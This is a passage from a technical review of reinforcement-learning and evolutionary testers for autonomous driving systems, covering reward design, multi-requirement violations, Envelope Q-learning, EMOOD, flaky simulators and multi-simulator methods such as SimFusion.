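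On the left turn, the road bends soon after the start, and the first obstacle stands where the curve begins, directly ahead of the starting point. A front vehicle that keeps going straight hits the obstacle and blocks the lane. Random testing repeatedly caused this crash. The DQN instead learned to steer the front vehicle back towards the ego vehicle. The average distance between the two vehicles shrank over the four hours, but they seldom collided.

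The reward encouraged this behaviour. The agent received up to 100 at every step for closeness, as well as 1,000,000 for a collision. On the other two roads, steering to one side reduced the distance and led to a crash, so the same manoeuvre earned both rewards. On the left turn, the two rewards required different manoeuvres, and the DQN pursued the smaller reward, which it could collect immediately. It missed so many collisions that its average reward was lower than that of random testing.

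The discount factor of 0.9 probably made this worse. Suppose the agent receives a distance reward of 10 at every step and can double it by halving the gap. With discounting, the extra 10 per step is worth

$$10 + 10 \times 0.9 + 10 \times 0.9^2 + \dots = \frac{10}{1 - 0.9} = 100.$$

A collision that is certain to happen $k$ steps in the future is worth $1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.9^k$, which is about 5,150 at 50 steps but only 27 at 100 steps. Even an agent with perfect estimates would therefore choose halving the gap now over a crash 100 steps later, though 100 steps is just 4% of the longest run.

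The DQN also had little time to learn from a rare collision. Its buffer held 2,000 past steps, fewer than the longest simulation took, so it could lose its record of a collision before the next simulation ended.

### Why small changes cancel out

Random testing hit the obstacle on the left turn because it can hardly steer the front vehicle. Only four of the 17 actions affect that vehicle, and each has an opposite. A small turn to the left is soon followed by a small turn to the right, so the vehicle continues almost straight.

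In 100 steps, a random tester makes about 12 steering changes of 0.01 each, on a scale from −1 to 1. Since each is equally likely to go left or right, the typical net change is

$$0.01 \times \sqrt{100 \times \frac{2}{17}} \approx 0.034.$$

A tester that steered left at each of those steps would reach full lock. Throttle changes are ten times larger, so the same calculation gives a typical net change of 0.34, about a third of the throttle's range. Random testing can therefore change the front vehicle's speed considerably while barely turning it. That suited the left turn, where the obstacle was straight ahead, but not the other two roads, where the obstacles stood to one side.

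Small changes also make learning harder, because each one has almost no visible effect and the reward that follows gives the agent little information.

### Four proposed repairs

Giamattei and colleagues propose replacing the distance reward with the probability of a collision, the reward DeepCollision uses. Distance doesn't reflect how the vehicles are moving. Two cars driving side by side at the same speed, three metres apart, would give the tester a reward of 1/3. A car travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stopped car 20 metres away would give only 1/20, although it would crash in two seconds. A collision probability that accounts for speed and position should rank the second case higher. But it might not fully solve the problem on the left turn, because the danger to the ego vehicle may remain low until the front vehicle has hit the obstacle.

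The second proposal is to replace the absolute positions in the state with positions relative to the ego vehicle or the lane, so that the agent can apply what it learns on one stretch of road to others. On a fixed route, however, absolute position is the agent's only information about where the obstacles are. Without it, the state would need to include the distance and direction of nearby obstacles for the agent to learn to aim for them.

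Another fix is to hold each action for several simulator steps before the agent chooses again. The reward then covers the whole period and reflects the action's effect more accurately. The agent also discounts distant crashes less, because fewer decisions come before them. If every action lasts 40 steps, a collision 100 steps away is at most three decisions away, and its discounted value rises from 27 to at least 729,000.

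The last proposal is to let the agent choose manoeuvres such as changing lane or overtaking, while a separate controller works out the throttle and steering. The agent then doesn't have to discover that a lane change takes dozens of matching adjustments, and opposite adjustments can't cancel out halfway through. However, in most of the collisions here, the front vehicle blocked the lane after running into a roadside obstacle, which a controller built to drive properly may never do.

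### Testers that use these designs

No later study appears to have added the four repairs to the original set-up one at a time, so the evidence comes from testers that combine several of them.

*Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which shares two authors with the replication, describes a DQN that drives the vehicle in front and chooses one of five manoeuvres every second. Its reward function penalises the front vehicle for pulling away and rewards closeness mainly when the gap is shrinking. The trained DQN caused a collision in 95% of simulations, compared with 39% for a tester that chose from the same five manoeuvres at random, so the manoeuvres alone do not explain the difference.

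The conditions were much easier than in the TransFuser experiments. The system under test was a small DQN in HighwayEnv, a simple highway simulator, and the two vehicles started no more than two metres apart lengthwise. The tester began with a copy of the tested system's network, so it could already drive. It then trained for 2,000 simulations, which would take about a week if each took five minutes, as in the MORLOT experiments.

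Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, applied similar ideas in the CARLA simulator to test Interfuser, an end-to-end driving system. Their testers control two other vehicles, with six manoeuvres for each, such as a lane change or emergency braking. Each choice applies for 40 simulator steps. The state still includes absolute positions but adds five relative values for each vehicle, including its distance and the difference in heading. Rewards can use time to collision as well as distance.

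In a pilot study, both of Wu and colleagues' deep reinforcement learners significantly outperformed random testing at finding scenarios that broke more than one requirement. This is the most relevant evidence for the repairs because it comes from the same simulator and a comparable driving system. It doesn't show which change helped, and the learners also had more experience. In the main experiment, they trained for 1,200 simulations of five decisions each, or up to 240,000 simulator steps. A four-hour MORLOT run has at most half as many steps.

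Some testers simplify the actions even further. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, give the tester's vehicle only three commands: slow down, cruise and speed up. The state includes the other vehicle's heading relative to the tester's own. The main part of the reward is

$$\sin(\alpha)\, r_{adv} + \cos(\alpha)\, r_{eff},$$

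where $r_{adv}$ combines four measures of how strongly the tester interferes with the car under test, and $r_{eff}$ rewards efficient driving. The setting $\alpha$ runs from 0, which gives no weight to interference, to $\pi/2$, which gives none to efficiency. Further terms cover collisions and breaches of driving norms. Guo and colleagues report that changing $\alpha$ adjusted the tester's aggressiveness and that the method exposed weak decisions at intersections, in merging traffic and on highways.

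Realism is another reason to use manoeuvres. *MARL-OT* (2025) describes a tester in which several learning agents produce continuous movements. A set of rules then converts these into acceleration, deceleration, braking or a lane change to either side, so that the vehicles behave more naturally.

A learner can also succeed with direct control of throttle and steering. In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) used soft actor-critic, a deep learning method that can choose any value in a continuous range, so it doesn't have to build a turn from fixed steps of 0.01. The learner earned rewards at ordinary steps for moving forward and driving fast, and a separate reward at the end for causing other vehicles to crash while staying safe itself. They compared it with cross-entropy sampling, which repeatedly shifts its random choices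 towards those that worked best. They tested both methods on a rule-based cruise control that could change lanes.

| Scenario | Tester | Failures per 1,000 simulations | Seconds per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-lane highway | Soft actor-critic | 155 | 7.2 |
| | Cross-entropy sampling | 118 | 2.2 |
| Single-lane line of cars | Soft actor-critic | 104 | 7.3 |
| | Cross-entropy sampling | 528 | 3.6 |

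Chang and colleagues conclude that the learner was more sample-efficient on the multi-lane highway, where steering matters, and less so in the single lane. Its simulations also took longer. Cross-entropy sampling found about two and a half times as many failures per second as the learner did on the multi-lane highway, and about ten times as many in the single lane.

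## Breaking several linked requirements in the same scenario

MORLOT treats requirements as independent, so hitting a pedestrian in one scenario and missing the deadline in another counts for as much as doing both in a single drive. Wu and colleagues set a different goal. For a chosen set $R$ of requirements, their testers look for one scenario $t$ in which

$$v_{max}(r,d,E,t) > \epsilon_r \quad \text{for every } r \in R.$$

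The violations can happen at different moments, as long as they happen in the same run.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Targeting Requirements Violations of Autonomous Driving Systems by Dynamic Evolutionary Search*, use two crashes at an intersection to show why scenarios that break several requirements are useful. In the first, another vehicle crosses at high speed, and the ego vehicle brakes but cannot stop in time. In the second, the other vehicle is slightly slower, and the ego vehicle breaks the speed limit trying to get ahead of it. A tester that records only collisions would treat these as the same failure. The speeding violation gives the engineer a clue that the ego vehicle might have avoided the second crash by slowing down.

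### Requirements that pull apart and requirements that fail together

When the vehicle in front suddenly slows, the ego vehicle can brake hard, which keeps its distance but jolts its passengers, or brake gently, which keeps the ride smooth but lets the gap get too small. The distance and comfort requirements conflict here, so a tester that pushes towards one violation makes the other less likely. But if another vehicle cuts in and stops, the ego vehicle brakes hard and then waits behind it until the time runs out, violating both the comfort and destination requirements.

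Wu and colleagues looked for such links between five quantities: distance, time to collision, the share of the route completed, jerk and speed difference. Distance and jerk had a rank correlation of 0.33, so jerkier drives tended to have larger gaps, as in the first example. Route completion and jerk had a correlation of −0.48, so jerkier drives tended to complete less of the route. Since an unfinished route is a violation, these two requirements tended to be violated together.

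The two strongest correlations both involved speed difference. Its correlation with jerk was −0.53, and since a high value of either is a violation, a scenario that violates one requirement tends not to violate the other. Its correlation with route completion was −0.54, and these two requirements tend to fail together because low route completion is a violation.

The rules of the experiment can also link requirements. If a simulation ends at the first collision, every crash before the destination also leaves the route unfinished.

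### What a weighted sum hides

The simplest way to train a learner on two requirements is to add their rewards using fixed weights. The invented scores below run from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.4 or more counts as a violation.

| Scenario | Keep a safe distance | Drive smoothly | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

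Only C breaks both requirements, but it has the lowest sum. Changing the weights does not help. If the distance requirement has weight $w$ and the comfort requirement has weight $1-w$, the sums are

$$A = 0.1 + 0.8w, \qquad B = 0.9 - 0.8w, \qquad C = 0.45.$$

A scores at least 0.5 when $w$ is 0.5 or more, and B scores at least 0.5 when $w$ is 0.5 or less, so one of them always beats C.

A weighted sum can still suit a different goal, such as finding as many distinct violations as possible, which is what *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) uses it for. A and B are both good finds for that goal, and searching for compromises between them would be a distraction.

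### How Envelope Q-learning works

Wu and colleagues compared Envelope Q-learning with a DQN based on DeepCollision and trained on an equally weighted sum of rewards. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) introduced Envelope Q-learning for cases where people weigh competing goals differently, such as a virtual assistant whose users may prefer short answers or thorough ones. One network learns good behaviour for every weighting, so it does not need retraining when the preference changes.

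The method keeps the rewards separate, as a vector with one number per requirement. Training goes as follows:

1. The agent draws a random set of weights $\omega$, such as 0.5 for each of two requirements.
2. The network takes both the state and the weights as input. For every action, it estimates a vector $Q(s,a,\omega)$ of future rewards.
3. The agent usually takes the action with the highest weighted total, $\omega^{T}Q(s,a,\omega)$, and sometimes a random one.
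4. It stores the state, the action, the reward vector and the next state, but not the weights. It can therefore learn from the same step again later under other weights.
5. It computes a fresh estimate $y$ for each stored step and adjusts the network towards it.

The fresh estimate differs from the one in an ordinary DQN because it takes the maximum over weights as well as actions:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a^*,\omega^*), \qquad (a^*,\omega^*) = \arg\max_{a,\,\omega'} \omega^{T}Q(s',a,\omega').$$

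Suppose the current weights are 0.5 and 0.5. With these as input, the network's best estimate for the next state is (3, 3), which has a weighted total of 3. With 0.9 and 0.1 as input, it estimates (7, 2) for some action. This second vector has a weighted total of 4.5 under the current weights, so the agent uses it instead. If the reward just received is (1, 0) and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the new estimate is (7.3, 1.8). The agent thus uses what it learned under one weighting to improve its behaviour under another. Trying every weighting would take too long, so in practice the agent tries a random sample.

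The network then learns by reducing a loss with two parts:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - Q\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lvert \omega^{T}y - \omega^{T}Q\rvert.$$

The first part measures the error for each requirement separately, and the second only the error in the weighted total. If the network estimates (5.3, 3.8) for the step above, it is 2 too low on one requirement and 2 too high on the other. The first part is then 4 + 4 = 8, while the second is 0 because both weighted totals are 4.55.

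The second part alone could therefore leave large errors. But the first part is hard to minimise alone, because the best behaviour jumps between many separate solutions as the weights change. Training starts with $\lambda = 0$, which brings each estimate close to the agent's actual expected rewards, and slowly raises $\lambda$ to 1.

Envelope Q-learning varies the weights but still ranks behaviour by a weighted sum, and no choice of weights would rank scenario C first in the example above. Yang and colleagues show the same limit in a diagram where one possible compromise is not the best choice under any weights. They mention earlier methods that score behaviour by its lowest reward, or by the number of objectives that pass a threshold. The lowest score is 0.10 for A and B and 0.45 for C, so either rule would pick C. These rules suit a search for joint violations more directly than either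 of the learners that Wu and colleagues compared.

### An early advantage that mostly disappeared

Wu and colleagues first published their work as *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Critical Scenario Generation of Autonomous Vehicles*. That version covered two requirements, avoiding collisions and completing the route in time. At each step, the tester chose one of 36 ways to add a vehicle or a pedestrian near the ego vehicle. After it trained for 1,200 simulations, the researchers evaluated it on 100 more for each of six roads. The table shows how many of each road's 100 scenarios broke both requirements.

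| Tester | Road 1 | Road 2 | Road 3 | Road 4 | Road 5 | Road 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| DQN on a weighted sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 17 | 15 | 2 | 33 | 0 | 1 |

Envelope Q-learning was significantly better than random testing on roads 1, 2 and 4, and the other differences were not significant. The DQN did worse than random testing and caused no collisions in 600 scenarios. On road 4, it made the car miss its deadline in 99 of 100 scenarios. Wu and colleagues suggested that the fixed weights had led the DQN to maximise one reward at the expense of the other.

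These counts are less informative about joint violations than they seem, because the study counted a collision as a failure to complete the route. By that definition, every crash broke both requirements. On most roads the joint count equals the number of crashes, but the published figures do not fully follow the definition. On road 1, for example, Envelope Q-learning caused 25 crashes but only 17 joint violations.

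In the revised study, the testers could observe the two vehicles they controlled, whereas in the first version, the state described only the ego vehicle. The researchers tested InterFuser on all ten pairs of the five requirements and on six roads, again with 100 evaluation simulations. After the pilot study, they left random testing out of the main experiment.

With this design, the DQN nearly caught up. The table gives averages over all pairs and roads, scaled from 0 to 1.

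| Measure | Envelope Q-learning | DQN on a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios that broke a given requirement | 0.595 | 0.561 |
| Scenarios that broke both requirements | 0.323 | 0.272 |
| Severity of single violations | 0.543 | 0.586 |
| Severity of joint violations | 0.543 | 0.568 |
| Collisions | 0.452 | 0.438 |

Wu and colleagues used odds ratios to compare the counts. If 32.3% of one learner's scenarios are joint violations, the odds are 0.323/0.677, or 0.48. If the other learner's share is 27.2%, its odds are 0.37. The ratio is about 1.28, close to the published 1.27, so the scaled averages can be read as shares of all scenarios.

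Envelope Q-learning broke requirements slightly more often, while the DQN's violations were slightly more severe. Both differences were small but statistically significant. The difference in collisions was not significant.

A fixed sum is therefore probably not the only reason the DQN failed in the first version. A learner that cannot observe the other vehicles has trouble steering towards a crash whatever its reward. The two versions differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. The main experiment also did not include random testing, so it is unclear how many of the joint violations would have happened by chance.

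### The effect of the pair

The averages hide large differences between pairs. In the table below, an odds ratio above 1 favours Envelope Q-learning, and an asterisk marks a significant difference.

| Pair | How the requirements are linked | Joint violations | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and route completion | No significant link | 1.18 | 1.03 |
| Distance and jerk | Pull apart (0.33) | 0.88 | 2.57* |
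| Distance and speed difference | Fail together, weakly (−0.10) | 1.25 | 0.60* |
| Route completion and jerk | Fail together (−0.48) | 1.62* | 0.50 |
| Route completion and speed difference | Fail together (−0.54) | 1.94* | 12.25* |
| Jerk and speed difference | Pull apart (−0.53) | 3.26* | 12.98* |

Envelope Q-learning caused significantly more joint violations only for the three pairs of requirements with the strongest links. This fits the idea that separate rewards help when requirements affect each other, but three pairs is a small sample, and all three effects are small by the convention the study used.

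In the last pair, the odds of a jerk violation were 3.5 times as high with Envelope Q-learning, while violations of the speed-difference requirement did not differ significantly. The gain in joint violations therefore came almost entirely from jerk. A DQN trained on the sum can reach a high total from speed difference alone, as in scenarios A and B above.

The other four pairs include time to collision, which neither learner violated often enough to compare. If neither violated it at all, the remaining six pairs account for every joint violation, and their shares rise to about 54% for Envelope Q-learning and 45% for the DQN.

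Wu and colleagues suggest that InterFuser controls its time to collision strictly. But both learners caused collisions in these four pairs, and a car's time to collision falls to zero as it crashes. The study's scoring method may be part of the explanation. The first version of the study averaged time to collision over each run, which gave values as high as 14 seconds for runs that ended in a crash. If the revised study did the same, its scores would not show how low the time to collision fell during a run.

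Envelope Q-learning did worse than the DQN when the tester could not break one of the requirements. When time to collision was paired with speed difference, the DQN's odds of breaking the speed-difference requirement were about 15 times those of Envelope Q-learning. When it was paired with jerk, the DQN's odds of a jerk violation were five times as high. The DQN is trained on a fixed sum, so when one term hardly changes, it can concentrate on the other. Envelope Q-learning keeps drawing weights that favour the requirement it cannot break, and has to learn what to do under those weights too. MORLOT wasted simulations on static objects for a similar reason.

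The choice of road affected the results much less than the choice of pair. Four roads were straight, with different lanes and traffic directions, one had a four-way intersection, and one had a damaged surface. On each individual road, the differences between the learners in violations, severity and collisions were insignificant or small.

### Measuring the variety of scenarios

Envelope Q-learning had a clearer advantage in variety. The revised study measured variety in four ways, because a single count can mislead. The simplest counts the distinct sequences of manoeuvres that the other vehicles performed. If one vehicle changes lane and then brakes four times, and another changes lane, brakes three times and speeds up, the count is two, even though four of the five manoeuvres match.

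Two further measures, one of them weighted, therefore compare the sequences manoeuvre by manoeuvre. The fourth measure compares how the vehicles moved. It uses dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two recordings in time until they match as closely as possible, then measures the remaining difference. This way, two overtaking manoeuvres can count as similar even if one takes a second longer.

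Envelope Q-learning and the DQN produced nearly the same number of distinct sequences, with a negligible odds ratio of 1.39. But the DQN's sequences were mostly variations on similar behaviour, and the comparisons favoured Envelope Q-learning, with effect sizes of 0.65 and 0.90 for manoeuvres and 0.81 for movement.

Most of these measures cover every scenario, including those in which the car broke no requirements, so they do not show that the failures were more varied. They also do not show how many separate faults an engineer would find.

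### Searching for combinations with EMOOD

Pairs are only some of the possible combinations. Seven requirements form 21 pairs, but each requirement can be either broken or satisfied, which gives

$$2^7 = 128$$

outcomes, including the one where the car breaks nothing. Luo and colleagues call each outcome a violation pattern. Their tester, EMOOD, uses evolutionary search to find as many patterns as possible, starting with the most serious.

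Luo and colleagues tested it on a prototype path planner from Mazda. The planner chooses the path with the lowest weighted cost, and they do not describe it as a DNN. Its seven requirements cover steering angle, distance from other objects, the speed limit, red lights, lane keeping, and sudden changes in speed or acceleration.

EMOOD first ranks the patterns by importance. Impossible steering angles come first, then unsafe distances, then traffic offences, then discomfort. If two patterns are equal at the highest level, the number of violations at the next level decides. The search then repeats three steps:

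1. It takes the pattern at the top of the list as its target. It uses NSGA-III, a successor to NSGA-II for four or more objectives, to look for a scenario that breaks exactly the requirements in the pattern and satisfies the rest.
2. It stops when it finds the target or uses up the generations allowed for that round. It also crosses off any other patterns that turned up along the way.
3. It reorders the remaining patterns by combining their importance with an estimate of how likely each is to occur.

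EMOOD bases the estimate on similar patterns. If it has found a scenario that breaks the distance, speed and lane requirements, it ranks the pattern with only the distance and speed violations higher. If it has searched for the three-part pattern without success, it ranks the two-part pattern lower. This second rule is questionable, since the search may have failed only because the car never leaves its lane. The car might still speed and get too close in the same run.

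The rules worked well overall in the experiment. Luo and colleagues ran each method ten times in two situations, overtaking a slow vehicle and turning right at an intersection. Each run evaluated 20,000 scenarios. The table gives the average number of patterns found.

| Method | Overtaking | Turning right |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 11.8 | 21.2 |
| NSGA-III, always aiming to break all seven requirements | 18.8 | 22.8 |
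| NSGA-III, working down the list by importance | 26.0 | 25.6 |
| EMOOD | 30.7 | 28.8 |

The method in each row did significantly better than the one above it. Unlike the SAMOTA and MORLOT experiments, this one therefore shows what each part of the method contributes. EMOOD's advantage over random testing was greater in the overtaking situation, which had 15 variables to search, than in the turning situation, which had 12. But all ten EMOOD runs together found only 42 of the 128 patterns in the overtaking situation and 41 in the turning situation, although some of the others may be impossible.

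In one scenario from the turning situation, the car broke four requirements. It accelerated towards the intersection and reached 16.82 metres per second, just over the limit of 16.67. It then met a vehicle crossing from the left, braked abruptly and turned more sharply than the planner's limits allowed, and hit a vehicle coming from the right.

Luo and colleagues suspected that the planner was not sensitive enough to speeding, so they raised the penalty for paths that broke the speed limit and ran the scenario again. The car peaked at 15.9 metres per second, waited in another lane for the second vehicle to pass, and broke no requirement. Speeding had been the smallest of the four violations, but the change aimed at it removed them all. This was a single scenario, however, and a planner that avoids one crash by driving more slowly could still crash in others.

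An archive of patterns also loses less variety than one that keeps a single scenario per requirement. It keeps both of the intersection crashes that Luo and colleagues describe, while the other archive could keep only one. However, two crashes with different causes still share a pattern if they break the same requirements, and two otherwise identical crashes count as different if only one involves a trivial speeding offence.

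The main obstacle to using EMOOD on a system like TransFuser is the number of simulations. A run took 11 to 15 hours with 30 simulations in parallel. Simulations in the MORLOT experiments took five minutes each. At that speed, running 20,000 scenarios one after another would take 69 days, and a four-hour budget would be too short to simulate even the first population of 50.

Compound violations can also appear without a dedicated search. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs driving scenes as code and runs them in CARLA against Autoware, an open-source driving system. In one scene on a curve, a head-on collision occurred together with lane and red-light violations. Human assessors' violation counts mostly matched the software's. A tester could start a search like EMOOD's from such scenes instead of the random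 ones EMOOD uses at the start of each round.

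## Whether a simulated violation can be trusted: unstable and simplified simulators

Testers such as MOSA, SAMOTA and MORLOT simulate a scenario once and treat the result as final. But a scenario can be flaky, meaning that it can fail on one run and pass on the next even though neither the scenario nor the driving system has changed. If a flaky scenario fails on its only run, it enters the archive, and the tester stops searching for a more dependable violation.

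### One unlucky run can close an objective

Suppose that on every run there is a 5% chance of a false failure, meaning a violation that comes only from the simulator's instability. Over the 48 or so runs of a four-hour budget, the chance of at least one false failure is

$$1 - 0.95^{48} \approx 0.91.$$

Even at 1% per run, the chance is 38%. These figures are for a single requirement. A tester with six requirements has six objectives that a false failure could wrongly mark as achieved.

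A false pass does less harm than a false violation. The objective stays open, and the scenario may still score as a near miss and be kept as a parent for new scenarios. DeepHyperion, a road generator used in *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023), has the same weakness as an archive. It stores one road for each combination of features, such as the number of turns and the sharpest curve, and never replaces a road on which the car has already failed, so a false failure would stay.

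The obvious remedy is to rerun a failing scenario before archiving it. If every run has a 5% chance of a false failure, the chance of two in a row is 0.25%, and the risk of at least one false failure across 48 scenarios falls from 91% to 11%. This takes only two or three extra simulations.

However, some scenarios are probably much less stable than others. If a tenth of them fail half the time and the rest never fail, the overall rate is still 5%, but 2.5% of scenarios fail twice in a row. The chance that at least one of these enters the archive is then 70%. It is also debatable whether such failures are false. A car that crashes in half of all nearly identical drives has a weakness worth knowing about, so it would help to store each scenario's failure rate with it.

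### How often results change

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran random scenarios ten times each in CARLA and in BeamNG, a simulator with detailed vehicle physics. They fixed the random seeds they could control and made the simulators wait for the driving system at each step. They used 1,000 scenarios per set-up, except for TransFuser, which had 100 because each run took 12 minutes. The table shows the share of scenarios that passed in some runs and failed in others.

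| Set-up | Lane | Other vehicles | Static objects | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's own autopilot | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| Pylot in CARLA | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| TransFuser in CARLA | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG's own autopilot | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
| BeamNG's autopilot alone on a single-lane road | 1% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Pylot and TransFuser are the systems from the SAMOTA and MORLOT experiments. The 40% for TransFuser is a share of scenarios, not a chance per run. If every run had a 5% chance of a false failure, 40% of scenarios would fail at least once in ten runs ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). This makes the 5% in the example above plausible for lane keeping, though other patterns could produce 40%. For Pylot and other vehicles, the same calculation gives about 0.7% per run, or a 27% chance of at least one false failure in 48 runs.

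The lane limit was strict, at half a metre from the centre, so a small wobble could change the result.

The networks in Pylot and TransFuser showed no randomness of their own. Amini and colleagues suspect that small timing differences changed the images the systems received. Both simulators also add random noise to camera images. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, rendering and concurrent tasks as further sources of variation. Even tiny differences can build up in a closed loop.

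Amini and colleagues think Pylot was more stable because its separate controller can correct noisy network outputs. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because TransFuser also uses a separate step to convert its network's planned path into driving commands.

*Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) tested TransFuser++, a successor to TransFuser, on 128 CARLA scenarios. Over ten runs, the number of violations varied between runs in 40 of the scenarios (31%). Collisions with other vehicles varied most, while collisions with pedestrians did not vary. A different driving system in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, gave identical results every time in all 200 scenarios.

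Two of the CARLA scenarios show how different the causes of inconsistent results can be. In one, a simulator bug let the car drive through a street barrier on every run, but the collision sensor reported anything from zero to five collisions. In the other, the car met a red car at a four-way stop. Depending on the run, it crossed safely, hit the red car, got stuck facing it, or got stuck and then hit both the red car and a motorcyclist. This variation may reveal a real weakness in how the car handles junctions.

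Amini and colleagues looked for the same distinction in videos of 40 flaky scenarios from CARLA. Only one showed something physically impossible: the streets disappeared from under the car. In 11, vehicles behaved erratically, for example by spinning around. The other 28 showed normal driving with small differences between runs, such as a near miss on one and a collision on another. This is a good argument against discarding flaky tests, as *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) did with the 1% to 5% of tests that gave unstable results.

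### What reruns cost and what they gain

To measure the effect on test results, Amini and colleagues compared two versions of random testing. One ran each scenario once, and the other ran it ten times and kept the worst result. With Pylot, the first version found 19 scenarios in which the car came too close to another vehicle, and the second found 66. Both versions tried 1,000 scenarios. (The counts for CARLA's autopilot are hard to reconcile with the table above, so Pylot's are a safer guide.)

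The second version used ten times as many simulations and found three and a half times as many failures. At the first version's rate, running 10,000 different scenarios once each would have found about 190 failures. Reruns are therefore a poor way to find more failures, but they show which failures an engineer can reproduce.

Amini and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons between testers remain valid because researchers run each tester many times, although the absolute numbers of failures may be inaccurate. Osikowicz and colleagues warn that flaky scenarios could lead to wrong conclusions about which tester is better. Repetition averages out instability only if the instability affects all testers equally. A guided tester searches for near misses, where a small change can turn a pass into a failure, so it may collect more chance failures than random testing does, though neither study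 tested this. Repetition also cannot correct a consistent error, such as the collision-measurement flaw in the MORLOT comparison.

To reduce reruns, Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which scenarios are unstable, meaning that their fitness varies noticeably between runs, even if they never switch between pass and fail. The first classifier uses the scenario's settings and its fitness after one run. For Pylot, 92% of the scenarios this classifier flagged were unstable, and it caught 76% of all unstable ones. The tester reruns only the flagged scenarios, using a second classifier after each rerun to decide whether to continue, up to ten runs in total.

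With Pylot, this took 3,631 simulations, compared with 10,000 for running everything ten times. The worst violations it found were less severe than those from the full ten runs, but more severe than those from single runs. But the classifier first had to be trained on 1,000 scenarios run ten times each, which is about 39 days of computing at 5.6 minutes per run. Amini and colleagues also expect to need a new classifier for each pair of simulator and driving system.

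As a quicker check, Osikowicz and colleagues suggest running at least 30 random scenarios ten times each before an experiment. At five minutes per run, this still takes at least 25 hours, more than six times the time budget of one MORLOT run. Reruns take especially long in CARLA because, according to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), it tends to run slower than real time.

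Instability also makes it hard to confirm a repair. If a scenario fails in 30% of runs, it will pass three times in a row 34% of the time without any repair. An engineer needs nine passes in a row to bring that chance below 5%. *SensoDat* (2024) describes the opposite problem, in which a flaky test can block a version that has no new fault at companies that test software automatically before release.

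### Combining a fast simulator with a detailed one

A perfectly repeatable simulator can still be wrong if it leaves out something that matters on the road. SimFusion, the method that Sorokin and colleagues compared with learned surrogates, uses a simplified simulator where the simplification is expected not to change the result.

SimFusion first runs a sample of scenarios in both a fast and a detailed simulator and records whether they agree on pass or fail. It then trains a classifier on these results to estimate the probability of agreement from a scenario's settings. During the NSGA-II search, a scenario runs in the fast simulator if this probability is above 0.8 and in the detailed one otherwise. Predicting agreement should be easier than predicting fitness, because the classifier doesn't have to model how the car drives.

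Sorokin and colleagues tested two systems that research groups also run on real vehicles. Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, ran in CARLA and in its own simple simulator. FrenetiX, a path planner, ran in BeamNG and in CommonRoad, a two-dimensional simulator. Each test took between a quarter and just over half as long in the two simpler simulators as in the detailed ones. The table gives the average number of failures per search that were confirmed in the detailed simulator.

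| Scenario | Fast simulator only | Detailed simulator only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware Mini, pedestrian crosses | 16.7 | 76.2 | 246.8 |
| Autoware Mini, another car cuts in | 0 | 128.7 | 177.3 |
| FrenetiX, lane change on a highway | 6.2 | 16.2 | 43.8 |

SimFusion also ran 31% fewer detailed simulations than the search that used only the detailed simulator. The failures it found were more varied, covering 88% to 100% of the groups of similar failures, compared with 60% to 83%.

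Most of these gains seem to come from using two simulators rather than from the classifier that chooses between them. SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone with Autoware Mini, and 2.7 times as many with FrenetiX. Sorokin and colleagues credit the classifier because SimFusion also found 17% and 22% more failures than a version that chose between the simulators at random. But if that version had the same budget, it must have found about 1.8 and 2.2 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone.

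The three-hour search budget didn't include the 7.4 hours spent collecting training data for Autoware Mini, so the method is most worthwhile when the search is repeated. The budget also didn't include the later runs that confirmed failures in the detailed simulator.

The simulators agreed on 62% to 79% of scenarios, depending on the driving system, but mostly because the car passed in both. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the detailed one, where 20% of the pedestrian scenarios and 16% of the FrenetiX scenarios failed.

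The simplification matters even more for a DNN-enabled system. Autoware Mini's fast simulator supplies the true positions of obstacles, so it can't reveal a crash caused by a perception network missing a pedestrian. An end-to-end network that needs camera images could not run in such a simulator.

### Agreement between simulators and with a real car

SimFusion treats the detailed simulator's results as correct, but results also differ between detailed simulators. Biagiola and colleagues cite an earlier study that tested a pedestrian-detection system in PreScan, the simulator used for FITEST, and in another simulator, Pro-SiVIC. The two gave inconsistent results on safety violations.

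Biagiola and colleagues therefore proposed "digital siblings", two general-purpose simulators that together stand in for a more faithful one. They used BeamNG and Udacity's simulator to predict failures in the Donkey Car simulator, which is a digital twin, meaning a copy of one specific vehicle. The method has three steps:

1. DeepHyperion generates difficult roads separately in each sibling.
2. Each sibling also runs the roads generated in the other.
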